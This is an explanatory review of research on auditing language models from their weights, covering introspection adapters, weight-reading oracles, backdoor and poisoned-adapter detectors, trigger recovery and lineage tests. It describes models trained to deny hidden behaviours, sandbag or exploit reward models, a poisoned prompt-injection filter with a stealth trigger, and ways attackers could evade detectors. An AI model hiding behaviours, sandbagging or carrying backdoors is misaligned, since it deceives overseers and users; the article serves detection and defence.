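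The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's geopolitical interests. The models have been trained to deny the behaviour when asked. An AI agent investigated each model by chatting with it and using one extra tool, then made ten guesses about the behaviour. With the introspection adapter, at least one guess was right in 59% of investigations, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best existing tool that uses a model's internals. This lead is modest, and the measure is lenient because an auditor would still have to work out which of the ten guesses was right.

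Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on nine models of a kind an attacker could create through a fine-tuning service. These models refuse harmful requests in plain English but comply when the requests are encrypted. The correct behaviour was among the adapter's top five descriptions 57.8% of the time, and it appeared at least once for seven of the nine models. Individual descriptions were correct much less often, between 7% and 28% of the time, and none mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues attribute this omission to the cipher's name appearing only in users' messages, which the model wasn't trained to produce. Goel and colleagues found a similar failure with triggers, where the adapter could describe what a model did but not what set it off.

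A harder case was a model trained to exploit dozens of biases in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to hide that it did so. Across 100 general questions, the model's answers disclosed 16 of 52 behaviours with the adapter and two without it. The answers never mentioned the goal that connected these behaviours, which was to get high scores from the reward model. That goal would matter more to an auditor than one more known behaviour, because it could help predict behaviours nobody had listed.

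False reports are a problem too. When the adapter was applied to two models that the UK AI Security Institute had used in a sandbagging exercise, 33.0% of the replies described some kind of sandbagging. But so did 15.8% of the replies from comparable AuditBench models, which don't sandbag. A single report is weak evidence, and an auditor would need many replies and a set of comparison models to notice the difference. Even so, ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify the Institute's two models reliably.

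On new behaviours from the training categories, the share of correct reports rose with model size, from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, it was below 10% at every size. Shenoy and colleagues consider scale the most important reason their adapter transferred to new kinds of behaviour when Goel and colleagues' adapters didn't.

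### Imprint Reader

The question "What topic have you been trained on?" implies that there is a topic. Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, removed such hints and also asked for specific facts. They criticise both earlier methods for readily producing made-up descriptions of updates that contain no information.

Their training procedure starts with two copies of Qwen3 14B. They fine-tune one on eight questions and answers that all teach the same fact or behaviour, and save the resulting weight difference. They then add this difference to the other copy, the reader, and ask it something like "summarise the knowledge change you just experienced". They train the reader's own weights to make the correct description more probable, keeping the added difference fixed, and then remove the difference. The question doesn't depend on what the first copy learned, so the reader can work that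 out only from the weight difference.

The training data covered 8,592 facts and 8,592 behaviours. Chen and colleagues kept a fact only if the model could answer a question about it after fine-tuning but not before, and they applied a similar check to behaviours. A description therefore can't fail because the fine-tuned model never learned the content.

To discourage invented descriptions, a quarter of the training examples contained nothing to describe. In half of these, the added weight difference was zero, and in the other half it was random noise. The correct answer in both cases was that the model had learned no new fact or behaviour.

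This teaches the reader only a narrow kind of caution. Random noise looks very different from the result of fine-tuning, so the reader could learn to recognise it from simple statistics. Every genuine fine-tune in the training data came with a specific description, so the reader was never trained to say that a genuine change was present but unreadable, which is the answer an auditor would usually need. The losses on the empty and random updates fell quickly, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the fixed form of the expected answers, but training loss doesn't measure how often the reader abstains when it should.

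### What one success in 100 attempts hides

Chen and colleagues tested the reader on updates for 100 new facts and 100 new behaviours. For each update, they sampled 100 descriptions and had another language model judge them. An update passed if the judge accepted at least one description, a measure called Pass@100. Two of the fact updates and 16 of the behaviour updates passed.

If each attempt has a probability p of being right, an update passes with probability

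1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

If each description has a 1% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of 100 is correct is 63%. An update can therefore easily pass when 99 of its 100 descriptions are wrong. As few as two in 10,000 descriptions of facts could be correct, and as few as 16 in 10,000 descriptions of behaviours. Pass@100 doesn't measure the actual rate of correct descriptions or help identify which of the 100 is correct.

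The measure also magnifies mistakes by the judge. Chen and colleagues gave it strict instructions to accept a description only if it contained the complete fact or behaviour, and to quote the words that expressed it. But with 100 descriptions per update, a judge that wrongly accepted one description in 1,000 would pass about 10% of updates by accident. Behaviours are also easier to match by luck than facts, because a general statement about being cautious or structured fits many behaviours better than any general statement fits a fact in physics. One could measure the effect of luck by adding the wrong weight difference, generating another 100 descriptions, and counting how many still passed.

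Chen and colleagues ran a swap test of this kind, but on probabilities instead of generated text. They measured the probability the reader gave the correct description, first with the right weight difference added and then with one from another fact or behaviour. The right one made each token about 13% more probable on average, which multiplies the probability of a 20-token description by about 12. This is better evidence than the pass rates are that the reader gets specific information from the weights. In most cases, that information is evidently not enough to produce a correct description from scratch.

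Adding the wrong weight difference also made each token about 10% more probable than adding none. Some of the reader's apparent success therefore comes from detecting that fine-tuning took place, whatever its content.

### Editing a model with the reader's gradients

Besides using the reader to describe updates, Chen and colleagues used it to edit the original Qwen3 14B. They wrote a sentence such as "The update taught me to refuse unsafe or dangerous requests" and calculated the gradient of the reader's loss on it. They used this gradient to choose 0.5% of the rows in the original model's matrices and set those rows to zero.

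The edited model refused 64.1% of harmful prompts, up from 57.9%. When the sentence described a model that was more willing to comply, refusals fell to 55.4%. Using gradients from the original model instead of the reader didn't separate the two goals this way, so training the reader made a difference. The changes are small, however, at about 78 more refusals in one case and 31 fewer in the other, out of 1,253 harmful prompts. Chen and colleagues counted refusals by looking for set phrases. They give no refusal rates on harmless prompts for these edits, so the safer model may simply have refused more prompts of every kind.

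Chen and colleagues' choice of rows is also puzzling. Setting a row with weights w and gradient g to zero changes the loss by roughly −w·g. They removed the rows where w·g was most negative, which should raise the loss and make the target sentence less probable, yet refusals still moved in the intended direction. The estimate is crude for such a large change, but the result suggests that the edit works for a different reason than the method assumes.

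In another experiment, moving selected rows a small step against the gradient instead of deleting them raised the model's score on a test of tool use from 41.69% to 44.60%. Most of this gain didn't depend on a detailed description, since a vague sentence about getting better at using tools raised the score to 43.68%. Accuracy on two mathematics tests rose by about 0.2 percentage points, which is one question on the 500-question test.

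### Giving a language model the raw matrices

All three methods add the weight difference to a language model and run the result. Kabra and colleagues instead gave the weights to a separate model as input. They converted every row of a small transformer's matrices into a token for Qwen 2.5 3B and tagged each token with the name of its matrix. The input included nothing about a base model, so their oracle had only the finished weights to work from.

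The simulation results show that this kind of reading is still limited. Accuracy at multiplying a matrix by a vector stayed near 10%, the level of random guessing, for about 2,000 training steps and then jumped to about 92%, but it never improved without the tags. The 99.0% accuracy at simulating a whole transformer depended on ordinary code that chained together five calls to the language model.

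Kabra and colleagues then trained a version to answer 17 questions about weights, such as whether a network has dead neurons or a shortcut for certain inputs. It chose its answers from a fixed list of words. The networks it was trained on had harmless faults, such as amplified matrices or added noise, and none had a backdoor. They combined the answers to 13 of the questions into a suspicion score to look for backdoors.

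The oracle achieved an AUROC of 0.93 on the standard type of backdoor. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance. Across four types of backdoor, including some designed to evade detection, the oracle's AUROC was 0.81. In this mixed test, a simple hand-made statistic did slightly better than the oracle on the standard type (0.93 to 0.89) but much worse on a faint backdoor (0.45 to 0.77).

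The oracle caught 94% of the standard backdoors at a setting that also flagged 20% of clean networks. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, about 95% of the networks the oracle flagged would be clean.

It is unclear what the language model contributes. Several of the questions are about quantities that a line of code can compute exactly, such as the size of a matrix's weights. Kabra and colleagues didn't test whether a smaller detector without language, trained on the same faulty networks, would do just as well. The skill of computing with weights also mostly didn't carry over to answering questions about them. Starting from the model that had learned to simulate transformers lowered the overall AUROC for detection from 0.81 to 0.73.

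### The claim about GPT-6 Astra

These oracles needed special training to read networks with about 2,000 weights. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at MIT, and three collaborators claimed in a blog post, *Sparks of weight-space programming*, that a general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could do more. According to the Hindustan Times, they reported that Astra had worked out from a network's weights alone that the network was trained to play the video game Pong. Astra had also repaired a known fault in a small language model by changing its weights, which raised the model's score on a mathematics test sixfold, and had written the weights of a network that could play Go.

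If these results hold up, they are a notable advance, because nobody had to train a reader on thousands of labelled networks. But they are different achievements. Writing weights for a task you already understand is easier than reading weights produced by training, and compilers that turn short programs into transformer weights have existed for several years. The repair began with a known fault, and a sixfold gain is less surprising if that fault had been preventing the small model from using abilities it already had.

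The Pong result comes closest to describing an unknown network, but it is also the hardest to interpret, because the sizes of a network's input and output alone can narrow down the task. One test would be to shuffle the weights within each matrix and ask Astra again, much as Atkinson scrambled neurons to test his metanetwork. If Astra still answered "Pong", its answer couldn't have depended on what the network computes.

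Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who wasn't involved in the work, told the newspaper that Astra's abilities probably emerged only because its training included earlier experiments where people had done the same thing. This is quite plausible, because Pong is a standard exercise in machine learning courses. If he's right, Astra would be less likely to succeed on an unfamiliar hidden behaviour. The networks were also thousands of times smaller than Astra.

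### Reading weights or reporting on oneself

Chen and colleagues present their reader as the reverse of the earlier adapters, because they add the fine-tune to the reader instead of adding an adapter to the fine-tuned model. Mathematically, the two are the same. Writing R for everything that training changed in the reader,

(M + R) + ΔW = (M + ΔW) + R

Goel and colleagues make the same point about their own adapter. Either way, the weights being examined help produce the answer, so you can equally describe the system as a modified model reporting on itself. Khilar (2026) therefore groups Diff Interpretation Tuning with methods that run the suspect model. Khilar's own method, presented in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovers triggers without running it.

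Self-reports have a big practical advantage because the model can already use its own weights, and the adapter only has to turn that ability into words. Goel and colleagues reached a score of 4.73 on hidden topics with about 1,200 examples. A separate reader has to learn everything from scratch. Atkinson trained one to distinguish two kinds of network with 5,000 weights each, one that accepted any string of a's and one that accepted only strings of even length. The reader needed more than 100,000 examples to do this well.

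It isn't clear, though, whether self-reports involve reading weights. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their adapter works on the weights or on the activations the weights produce. The adapter may cause a faint version of the hidden behaviour and then describe that. This would explain why adapters report topics and missing refusals but not triggers or ciphers, which affect the activations only when they appear in the prompt.

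Self-reports are also easier for an attacker to interfere with. The AuditBench models had been trained to deny their behaviours under ordinary questioning, and the introspection adapter partly overcame this. But Shenoy and colleagues have published their adapters, so an attacker could add one to a model and train the model until it gave harmless answers. A separate model that reads the weights does not rely as directly on the suspect model's answers, although an attacker can still adjust the weights to make it produce a false description.

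### How to check a description

The researchers in these experiments could check each answer because they already knew the right one, but an auditor doesn't know it and can't spot a wrong answer from its wording. In Goel and colleagues' tests, the adapter described a model trained on the Vietnam War as being about the Great Wall of China. For a headline about removing armed officers from schools, it produced one about removing school uniforms.

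The most direct way to check a description is to predict the model's behaviour from it and then run the model. If a report describes a model that adds errors when asked to fix spelling, an auditor can give the base and fine-tuned models the same misspelled text and compare the results. This works well because the description includes the situation in which the behaviour occurs. Testing an adapter's reports this way, as AuditBench lets its agent do, is probably better than relying on the reports alone.

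If an adapter's description doesn't specify when a behavior appears, running the model may not show whether the description is correct. Suppose an adapter describes a model's hidden topic as the NBA, but basketball never comes up when an auditor asks the model 1,000 ordinary questions. The description may be false, or the topic may appear only after a trigger that the questions didn't include. The swap test can show whether a description depends on the particular weight difference, but a description that does can still be wrong.

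The report at least narrows the search for a trigger, because it is much easier to look for an input that makes a model mention basketball than for one that makes it misbehave in some unspecified way. Goel and colleagues suggest combining their method with automated searches for triggers.

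## Finding backdoors and poisoned fine-tunes in the weights

Backdoors are the strongest reason to read weights, because a model with one can pass every ordinary test. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters that turn a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model into a filter for prompt injections, which are messages that try to override an AI system's instructions. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones made one adapter let through every malicious test message that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Its accuracy on the ordinary test set was 95.7%, the same as that of an adapter trained without the poisoned examples.

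A tester has almost no chance of guessing such a phrase. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, trying every four-token phrase at a million a second would take around 185,000 years. The exact phrase isn't always needed, since Lelle's adapters also reacted to other RFCs (numbered documents that define internet standards). But citations of other standards in the same format triggered them only 17% of the time, so the tester would still have to think of trying RFCs.

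An examiner can try to detect whether a model has a backdoor, or to recover the trigger that activates it. Detection is easier and may be enough for someone who can download a different model. Recovery lets the examiner prove that the backdoor is real by typing the trigger into the model.

### Classifiers trained on clean and poisoned models

An early method for detecting backdoors in image classifiers needed only the weights. A backdoor usually makes the classifier assign every image containing the trigger to one class, and *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) reports that the final-layer weights for that class stand out. Checking for these outliers detected 98% of a varied collection of more than 650 backdoored models. It is less obvious which weights to check in a language model, because the hidden behaviour may be a whole paragraph or a change of attitude.

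Most later detectors learn from labelled examples. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried the simplest version of this idea, treating each weight as a coordinate and looking for a flat boundary between clean and poisoned models. They subtract the weights of the pretrained model that the networks started from, and divide each matrix by the standard deviation of its entries. They then keep the 1,000 weights that individually do most to tell the two groups apart. Logistic regression combines these into one score:

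p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c·x + b))

Here x is the list of 1,000 weights, c and b are numbers learned from the labelled models, and p is the estimated probability of a backdoor.

The usual measure of such a detector is AUC, which is the same as the AUROC that Kabra and colleagues used. If two poisoned models score 2 and 4 and two clean ones score 1 and 3, the poisoned model scores higher in three of the four pairings of a poisoned model with a clean one, so the AUC is 0.75.

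Huster and colleagues tested their detector on models from TrojAI, a programme on backdoors that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. In each round of its competition, the programme supplied labelled models for training and kept others hidden on a server. The detector's AUC was between 0.89 and 1.00 in five rounds, which covered image recognition, object detection, question answering and simulated control tasks. In a sixth round it was 0.52, barely better than guessing. The hidden models in that round had different triggers and came from a different distribution than the training models.

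Reordered neurons are also a problem for this method when networks start from different random values. Sorting the entries of each matrix by size before training the detector raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for classifiers of handwritten digits, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for classifiers of traffic signs. But sorting, like Unterthiner and colleagues' percentiles, discards all information about which neurons a weight connects, so a detector that works on sorted weights must be using the statistics of poisoned training rather than the specific connections that implement the backdoor. For models with a shared starting point, sorting mostly made detection worse, in one case lowering the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

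The method also requires labelled models, generally about 50 for each architecture. Producing them takes little compute for small classifiers, but it would be a large project for a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### What TrojAI found

The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes several years of such contests. One team's detector computed simple statistics of each layer, such as the mean, variance and norms, and passed them to a standard classifier. Its AUC was at least 0.95 in five of seven rounds, and 0.75 and 0.72 in the other two. In all but one round, it scanned every model in under an hour.

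Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when a reference set is available, but gets much worse on large and complex ones. Trigger inversion, which runs the model and searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour, arguably did best as models grew, but it takes far more computation.

A plausible reason for the decline is that a backdoor in a large model can be spread across many tiny changes that add up to a strong effect, while a small network may need a few conspicuous ones. Huster and colleagues saw something similar in question answering, where backdoors were easier to find in two simpler language models than in the more complex RoBERTa. They suggest using models with no more capacity than the task requires, but this is hardly practical for a general-purpose assistant.

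Reese and colleagues acknowledge that size isn't the only possible cause. A larger model gives the detector more features to choose from, so the detector needs more labelled models to avoid learning coincidences. If the number of labelled models stays the same, detection can get worse even when the backdoor's trace is just as strong. More labelled models would fix that problem, but not a decline caused by the trace disappearing.

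The programme also found that even "clean" models can learn exploitable shortcuts from ordinary data, such as always associating cows with grass, and that an attacker can use these much like a planted trigger. A detector that flags such a model is marked wrong in the contest, but it may have found a real weakness. The report calls traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, partly because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

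### Spectral detectors for adapters

Low-rank adapters should be easier to screen than whole models, because the file contains only the changes from fine-tuning and is small enough to scan quickly. Screening them also matters because public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters uploaded by strangers.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reason that a backdoor is a simple rule, so its weight change, ΔW, should be concentrated in a few directions. For each of the four attention matrices in one layer, they compute five statistics of ΔW: the largest singular value, the overall size, the largest singular value's share of the sum of singular values, the entropy of the singular values, and how extreme the largest entries are. An adapter with singular values of 8, 1 and 1 has a share of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.64, while one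 with 4, 3 and 3 has a share of 0.4 and an entropy of 1.09. They expect poisoned adapters to look more like the first.

The researchers trained a logistic regression on these 20 numbers from 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, separately for a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model with two to three billion parameters. The regressions made no mistakes on 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters per model.

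That is a very good result on a narrow test. The new poisoned adapters had the same two triggers as the training ones, "cf" and "Important update:", and the same range of poisoning rates, so the test didn't cover new kinds of attack. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume an attacker who isn't trying to evade the detector, and they have to recalibrate it for each model family.

They could sometimes tell what the backdoor did. In the Llama adapters, they translated the strongest direction of one matrix into tokens and looked for words like "HACK", since the hidden behaviour was to output "HACKED". With 5% of the training data poisoned, such a token ranked about fifth on average. With 1% poisoned, it was usually not in the top 20. This method didn't reveal the trigger, and neither did the adapters that describe themselves.

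### From an AUC of 1.00 to 0.65

Lelle's experiments contradict the idea that backdoors produce concentrated singular values. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, measures of concentration detected backdoors with an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.64. The two papers trained their adapters differently, and Lelle's adapters changed MLP matrices as well as attention. When Lelle replaced the output of one type of MLP matrix in four middle-to-late layers with a clean adapter's output, the trigger's success rate fell from 73% to 3%. Doing the same with an attention matrix never lowered it below 47%. A detector that uses only attention weights could miss a backdoor like this.

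What did work was a measure of how unevenly the fine-tuning had changed the model. For each of the 196 matrices, Lelle calculated

size = ‖ΔW‖ / √(rows × columns)

which is the typical magnitude of an entry in ΔW, and then took the standard deviation of the 196 sizes. In units of 10⁻⁴, this was between 1.024 and 1.052 for four clean adapters and between 1.062 and 1.119 for 30 poisoned ones. The AUC was 1.00, although the gap between the groups was only about 1%.

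On the seven-billion-parameter version of the same model, the groups overlapped almost completely. Clean adapters ranged from 0.578 to 0.632 and poisoned ones from 0.573 to 0.642. The AUC fell to 0.65, and none of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried did better than 0.70. The main cause was the random seed, which sets an adapter's starting values and the order of its training data. Poisoning moved the measure by about four times the normal variation between clean adapters in the smaller model, but by only about a quarter of that variation in the larger one.

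The larger model's backdoors were harder to see in these statistics, but they were no weaker. They were also easier to install, since 15 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate of 96%, while the smaller model needed 23 or more for a similarly reliable attack.

This comparison is too small to establish a general rule about model size. It includes only four clean adapters, so the AUC of 0.65 has a standard error of roughly 0.14, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from chance to about 0.9. The measure also failed on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, where its AUC was 0.56, although other statistics perfectly separated the six adapters tested there. A cut-off set for adapters with 16 pieces failed on other adapter sizes, catching no poisoned adapters with eight pieces and flagging every clean adapter with 32. These results suggest that the detectors need recalibrating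 for each type of model, and that recalibrating may not be enough.

Lelle's figures also suggest that the measure responds to the effect of contradictory training data, whether or not that data produces a working backdoor. Two adapters trained with five and ten poisoned examples scored 1.101 and 1.113, higher than the average adapter trained with 15 or 20, yet the trigger worked on them less than 2% of the time. A hub might want to reject those adapters too, but it shouldn't treat a high score as evidence of what an adapter does.

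### Ten poisoned adapters among 10,000

Suppose a hub has 10,000 adapters, ten of them poisoned, and a detector catches 95% of poisoned adapters and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. On average, it will flag 9.5 poisoned adapters and about 100 clean ones, so only about one flag in 12 will be correct.

The detector is still useful, because it cuts the number of adapters someone needs to examine from 10,000 to about 110. But if the hub deleted everything flagged, it would remove ten innocent uploads for every malicious one. For even half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

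None of these studies comes close to showing a rate that low. If a detector makes no mistakes on 50 clean adapters, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 6%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% requires testing about 3,000 clean adapters, as varied as those on the hub, without a false alarm. A high AUC isn't enough evidence either, because it averages over all clean models, while the number of false alarms depends on the few that look most suspicious.

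False alarms are less of a problem when they are easy to check. An examiner can test a warning in a few minutes if it comes with a candidate trigger, but otherwise still has to guess the trigger phrase.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Attempts to recover backdoor triggers have had poor results, even with full access to the model. Khilar cites a public contest in which gradient-based searches recovered about 16% of the planted triggers, roughly what random sentences achieved. Khilar's own method, released in November 2026, instead looks for the trigger in the weights. It is the work of one independent researcher and has not been peer reviewed.

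The examiner needs the suspect model, its base model and about six clean fine-tunes of that base. The reasoning is that training a model to detect a particular word must change how its early layers respond to that word. In the four-weight example, ΔW turns the input (1, 0) into (0, 0.6) and (0, 1) into (0, 0). If each input represented a token, fine-tuning would have changed the model's response to the first token but not the second.

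Khilar does the same for every token in the vocabulary. Let D be the difference between a matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in one of the clean fine-tunes, and let xₖ be the representation of token k when it reaches that matrix. The raw score is

σ(k) = average of ‖D xₖ‖

taken over the matrices that read the token at a given point in the network. To get xₖ, the examiner runs the base model with the token placed after neutral openings such as "In the year". The suspect itself never runs, which matters to anyone who doesn't trust it.

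The raw scores are nearly useless on their own. Fine-tunes of the same base model tend to strengthen the same directions, so tokens along those directions always score highly. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes, so most of what the score measures is a property of the base model.

To remove this shared part, Khilar calculates the same score for pairs of clean fine-tunes and records each token's mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k). The final score is

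z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Suppose the token "the" has a raw score of 5.0 in the suspect model, but normally scores 4.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its z-score is an unremarkable 0.5. If "ledger" has a raw score of 1.6 but normally scores 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its z-score is 6. Standardising therefore puts "ledger" far ahead of "the", even though its raw score is lower. Khilar tried both scores on three triggers, and found all three with the standardised score and none with the raw score.

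The method repeats this at several places in the early layers, takes each token's highest z, and returns the top-ranked token that consists of at least three letters. Applied to a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked out "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The examiner still has to work out the rest of the phrase, but that search is much smaller.

### What the 14 successes cover

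Khilar planted backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, both with about 360 million parameters. The models learned to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. When the prompt contained a trigger, they agreed with the user. The training data also included decoys such as "Quartz tally:", which shared a word with the trigger but appeared with correct answers, so a method that only detected unusual prefixes would often mistake a decoy for the trigger.

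The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar had fixed the scoring formula before creating these triggers, which makes the result more convincing than a score on examples used for development. But the 14 models contain only six different trigger phrases, because Khilar trained two or three models on each phrase, using different random seeds.

The task is also synthetic and unusually favourable. One training example in eight contained the trigger, a higher proportion than in the adapter studies, and every backdoor had the same effect. The method can't identify a trigger made of digits, so it would have missed the three-digit codes on which Goel and colleagues' adapters failed. Khilar hasn't tested the standardised score on any model above half a billion parameters. Given the drop that Lelle saw between 1.5 and seven billion, it may not work on large models.

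The same scores can be used to detect backdoors by flagging any model whose highest z exceeds anything seen in clean models. At first this flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate than the others. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight change removed the false alarms without missing any backdoors. Fine-tunes on a public hub differ in many more ways than learning rate, so results from six clean models are weak evidence of how often the detector would be wrong there.

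The method also doesn't find the mechanism that makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the backdoor had stopped working, yet its trigger still came first in the ranking. The score detects a correlate of the trigger that poisoned training leaves in the early layers, which is enough to identify the trigger. Khilar also reports that an attacker who knows the statistic can defeat it, and there are proofs that no efficient method can find some specially constructed backdoors from the weights.

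Where the method works, knowing one word of the trigger makes the backdoor much easier to disable. For six backdoors, deleting the recovered token from every prompt reduced the trigger's success rate from 100% to an average of 5%. Editing the weights to ignore the token reduced it to 10%. Further training on clean data, which doesn't require knowing the trigger, left the success rate at 99% in a larger set of 17 models.

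## Recovering a model's ancestry and training data

WeightWatch and Khilar's trigger search both require the suspect model's base model, but people who publish models often don't say what it is. On Hugging Face, the main public repository, naming a model's parent is optional and nobody checks what publishers enter. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) found that more than 60% of the models there had no information about their parent. But fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only slightly, so researchers can often identify the parent from the weights.

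### Building a family tree

MoTHer, a method from Horwitz and colleagues, measures the average distance between the corresponding weight matrices of every two models. In a family of 21 image models, this distance correlated at 0.99 with the number of parent–child links separating the two models. For adapters, the method instead uses the rank of the weight difference.

The distance from A to B is the same as from B to A, so it can't show which model came first. For that, MoTHer uses kurtosis, which measures how much of a layer's variation comes from a few extreme weights:

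kurtosis = average of (w − μ)⁴ / (average of (w − μ)²)²

Here w is a weight and μ is the layer's mean. The weights −1, −1, 1 and 1 have a kurtosis of 1, while −2, 2 and six zeros have the same variance but a kurtosis of 4. Horwitz and colleagues observed that kurtosis rises almost steadily during pretraining and falls almost steadily during fine-tuning. So of two related fine-tunes, the one with the higher kurtosis is probably the parent. An algorithm then searches for the tree with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for each link whose direction conflicts with the kurtosis.

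In tests on collections of 105 vision transformers, with five families in each collection, MoTHer got every link right for adapters of varying sizes, 96% for adapters of a single size and 94% for full fine-tunes. For a mixture of adapters and full fine-tunes, the paper gives 90% in the text but 83% in its table. MoTHer got three of the four links right among five published versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

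To use MoTHer, an auditor has to specify whether each model's last round of training was general or specialised. Each Stable Diffusion version was more general than the last, so the researchers had to reverse the kurtosis rule for them. An auditor who guessed wrong would tend to swap parents and children.

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a third model from the same family. To decide which of two models is the parent, the method takes the directions from each candidate to the other two models and picks the candidate whose directions have the lower cosine similarity. For example, suppose a parent's weights are (0, 0) and its two fine-tunes are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). From the parent, the directions to the fine-tunes are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. From the first fine-tune, the directions to the parent and the other fine-tune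 are (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.71.

The rule can fail if the third model's training changed the weights in a similar direction to the real child's, especially if it changed them much more. If the real child's change is a tenth as large as the third model's, a cosine above 0.05 between the two changes is enough to reverse the answer. The method chose the right parent in 95.3% of decisions on 176 language models from 16 families, and did better than kurtosis. However, Li and colleagues took the correct answers from what people had declared on Hugging Face, so any mistakes in those declarations are also in the test.

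The method also assumes that the models are related, which an auditor can often establish without their weights. On the same language models, an existing test that compares only their outputs found 91.3% of the related pairs, and 99.3% of the pairs it flagged were related.

Running the models can sometimes reveal even the direction of descent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) uses the fact that fine-tuning raises the probability a model gives to its training text, and that the model's descendants tend to keep this increase. The method identified 74% of parents correctly across 25 small family trees, where guessing would get at most 17%. But it needed the list of fine-tuning tasks and examples from the training data, while the weight-based methods needed neither.

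A tree can't represent a merged model, which has two or more parents. If every weight in such a model is 0.7 times one parent's weight plus 0.3 times the other's, ordinary least squares can recover the proportions. In *modelDNA* (2026), Bin Adil and Aamir did this from a sample of the weights and came within 0.011 of the published proportions for one merge.

### Testing whether two models are independent

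Resolving a dispute over a model's origin requires knowing how likely a resemblance is to arise by chance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a p-value, the probability of a resemblance at least this strong if the models are unrelated. The null hypothesis is that the two models started training from independently chosen random weights. Under this definition, two models trained on the same data still count as independent, and so does a model trained to imitate another's outputs (distillation).

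The test works because the order of hidden units is arbitrary. Random starting values don't favour any position, and the usual training algorithms treat all units alike. If model A is independent of model B, a copy of A with its hidden units shuffled is therefore just as likely to have arisen as A itself. Zhu and colleagues measure how similar A is to B, then repeat the measurement for many shuffled copies of A. If they use 99 copies, for example, and the real A is more similar to B than every copy is, the p-value is 1 in 100.

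Getting a much smaller p-value this way would take an enormous number of copies, so the paper also introduces a faster test. It pairs each hidden unit in A with a similar unit in B and checks whether the paired units occupy the same positions. If B is a fine-tune of A, unit 1 in A should match unit 1 in B, and so on. With ten units in unrelated models, the chance of all ten matching in order is about one in 3.6 million. Real layers have thousands of units, so the test uses the rank correlation between the positions of paired units, which has a known distribution for independent models. It then combines the results from all layers.

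Zhu and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. It gave a negligible p-value for all 69 related pairs, clearly separating them from the 141 independent ones. The related models included Llemma, which had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2. Simply comparing outputs was less reliable, because Code Llama's outputs differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than some independently trained models' outputs did.

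They also trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights. Across four tests and four checkpoints, only one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about what you'd expect by chance.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the exact test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which leaves the outputs unchanged. Zhu and colleagues designed another version of the test for MLPs whose hidden units each compute two sums and multiply them. It runs both models on some text and pairs their units twice, once using each sum. Shuffling moves both sums together, so the two pairings should still agree if the models are related. This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on the independent model pairs looked like proper p-values. It still detected a fine-tune of Llama 2 when the researchers replaced any one of its MLP layers with one trained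 from scratch.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, report a score that survives such rewriting and can be computed without running the models. On small benchmarks, it perfectly separated a model's descendants from both independent and distilled models. Neither result rules out that a more inventive disguise could succeed.

### Inherited flaws, licences and disputed origins

An auditor who knows a model's parent knows which flaws to look for. Ogawa and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial prompts developed on a pretrained model work better on its fine-tunes than prompts developed on unrelated models. The auditor can start with attacks known to work on the parent, but still has to test the fine-tuned model because further training may have removed a particular flaw.

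A model's licence often applies to everything derived from it, so enforcing the licence may require tracing several generations of models. The independence test alone isn't enough, because it doesn't distinguish a parent from a sibling or show which model came first. It also can't detect a breach of a licence that forbids training on a model's outputs, since it counts distilled models as independent.

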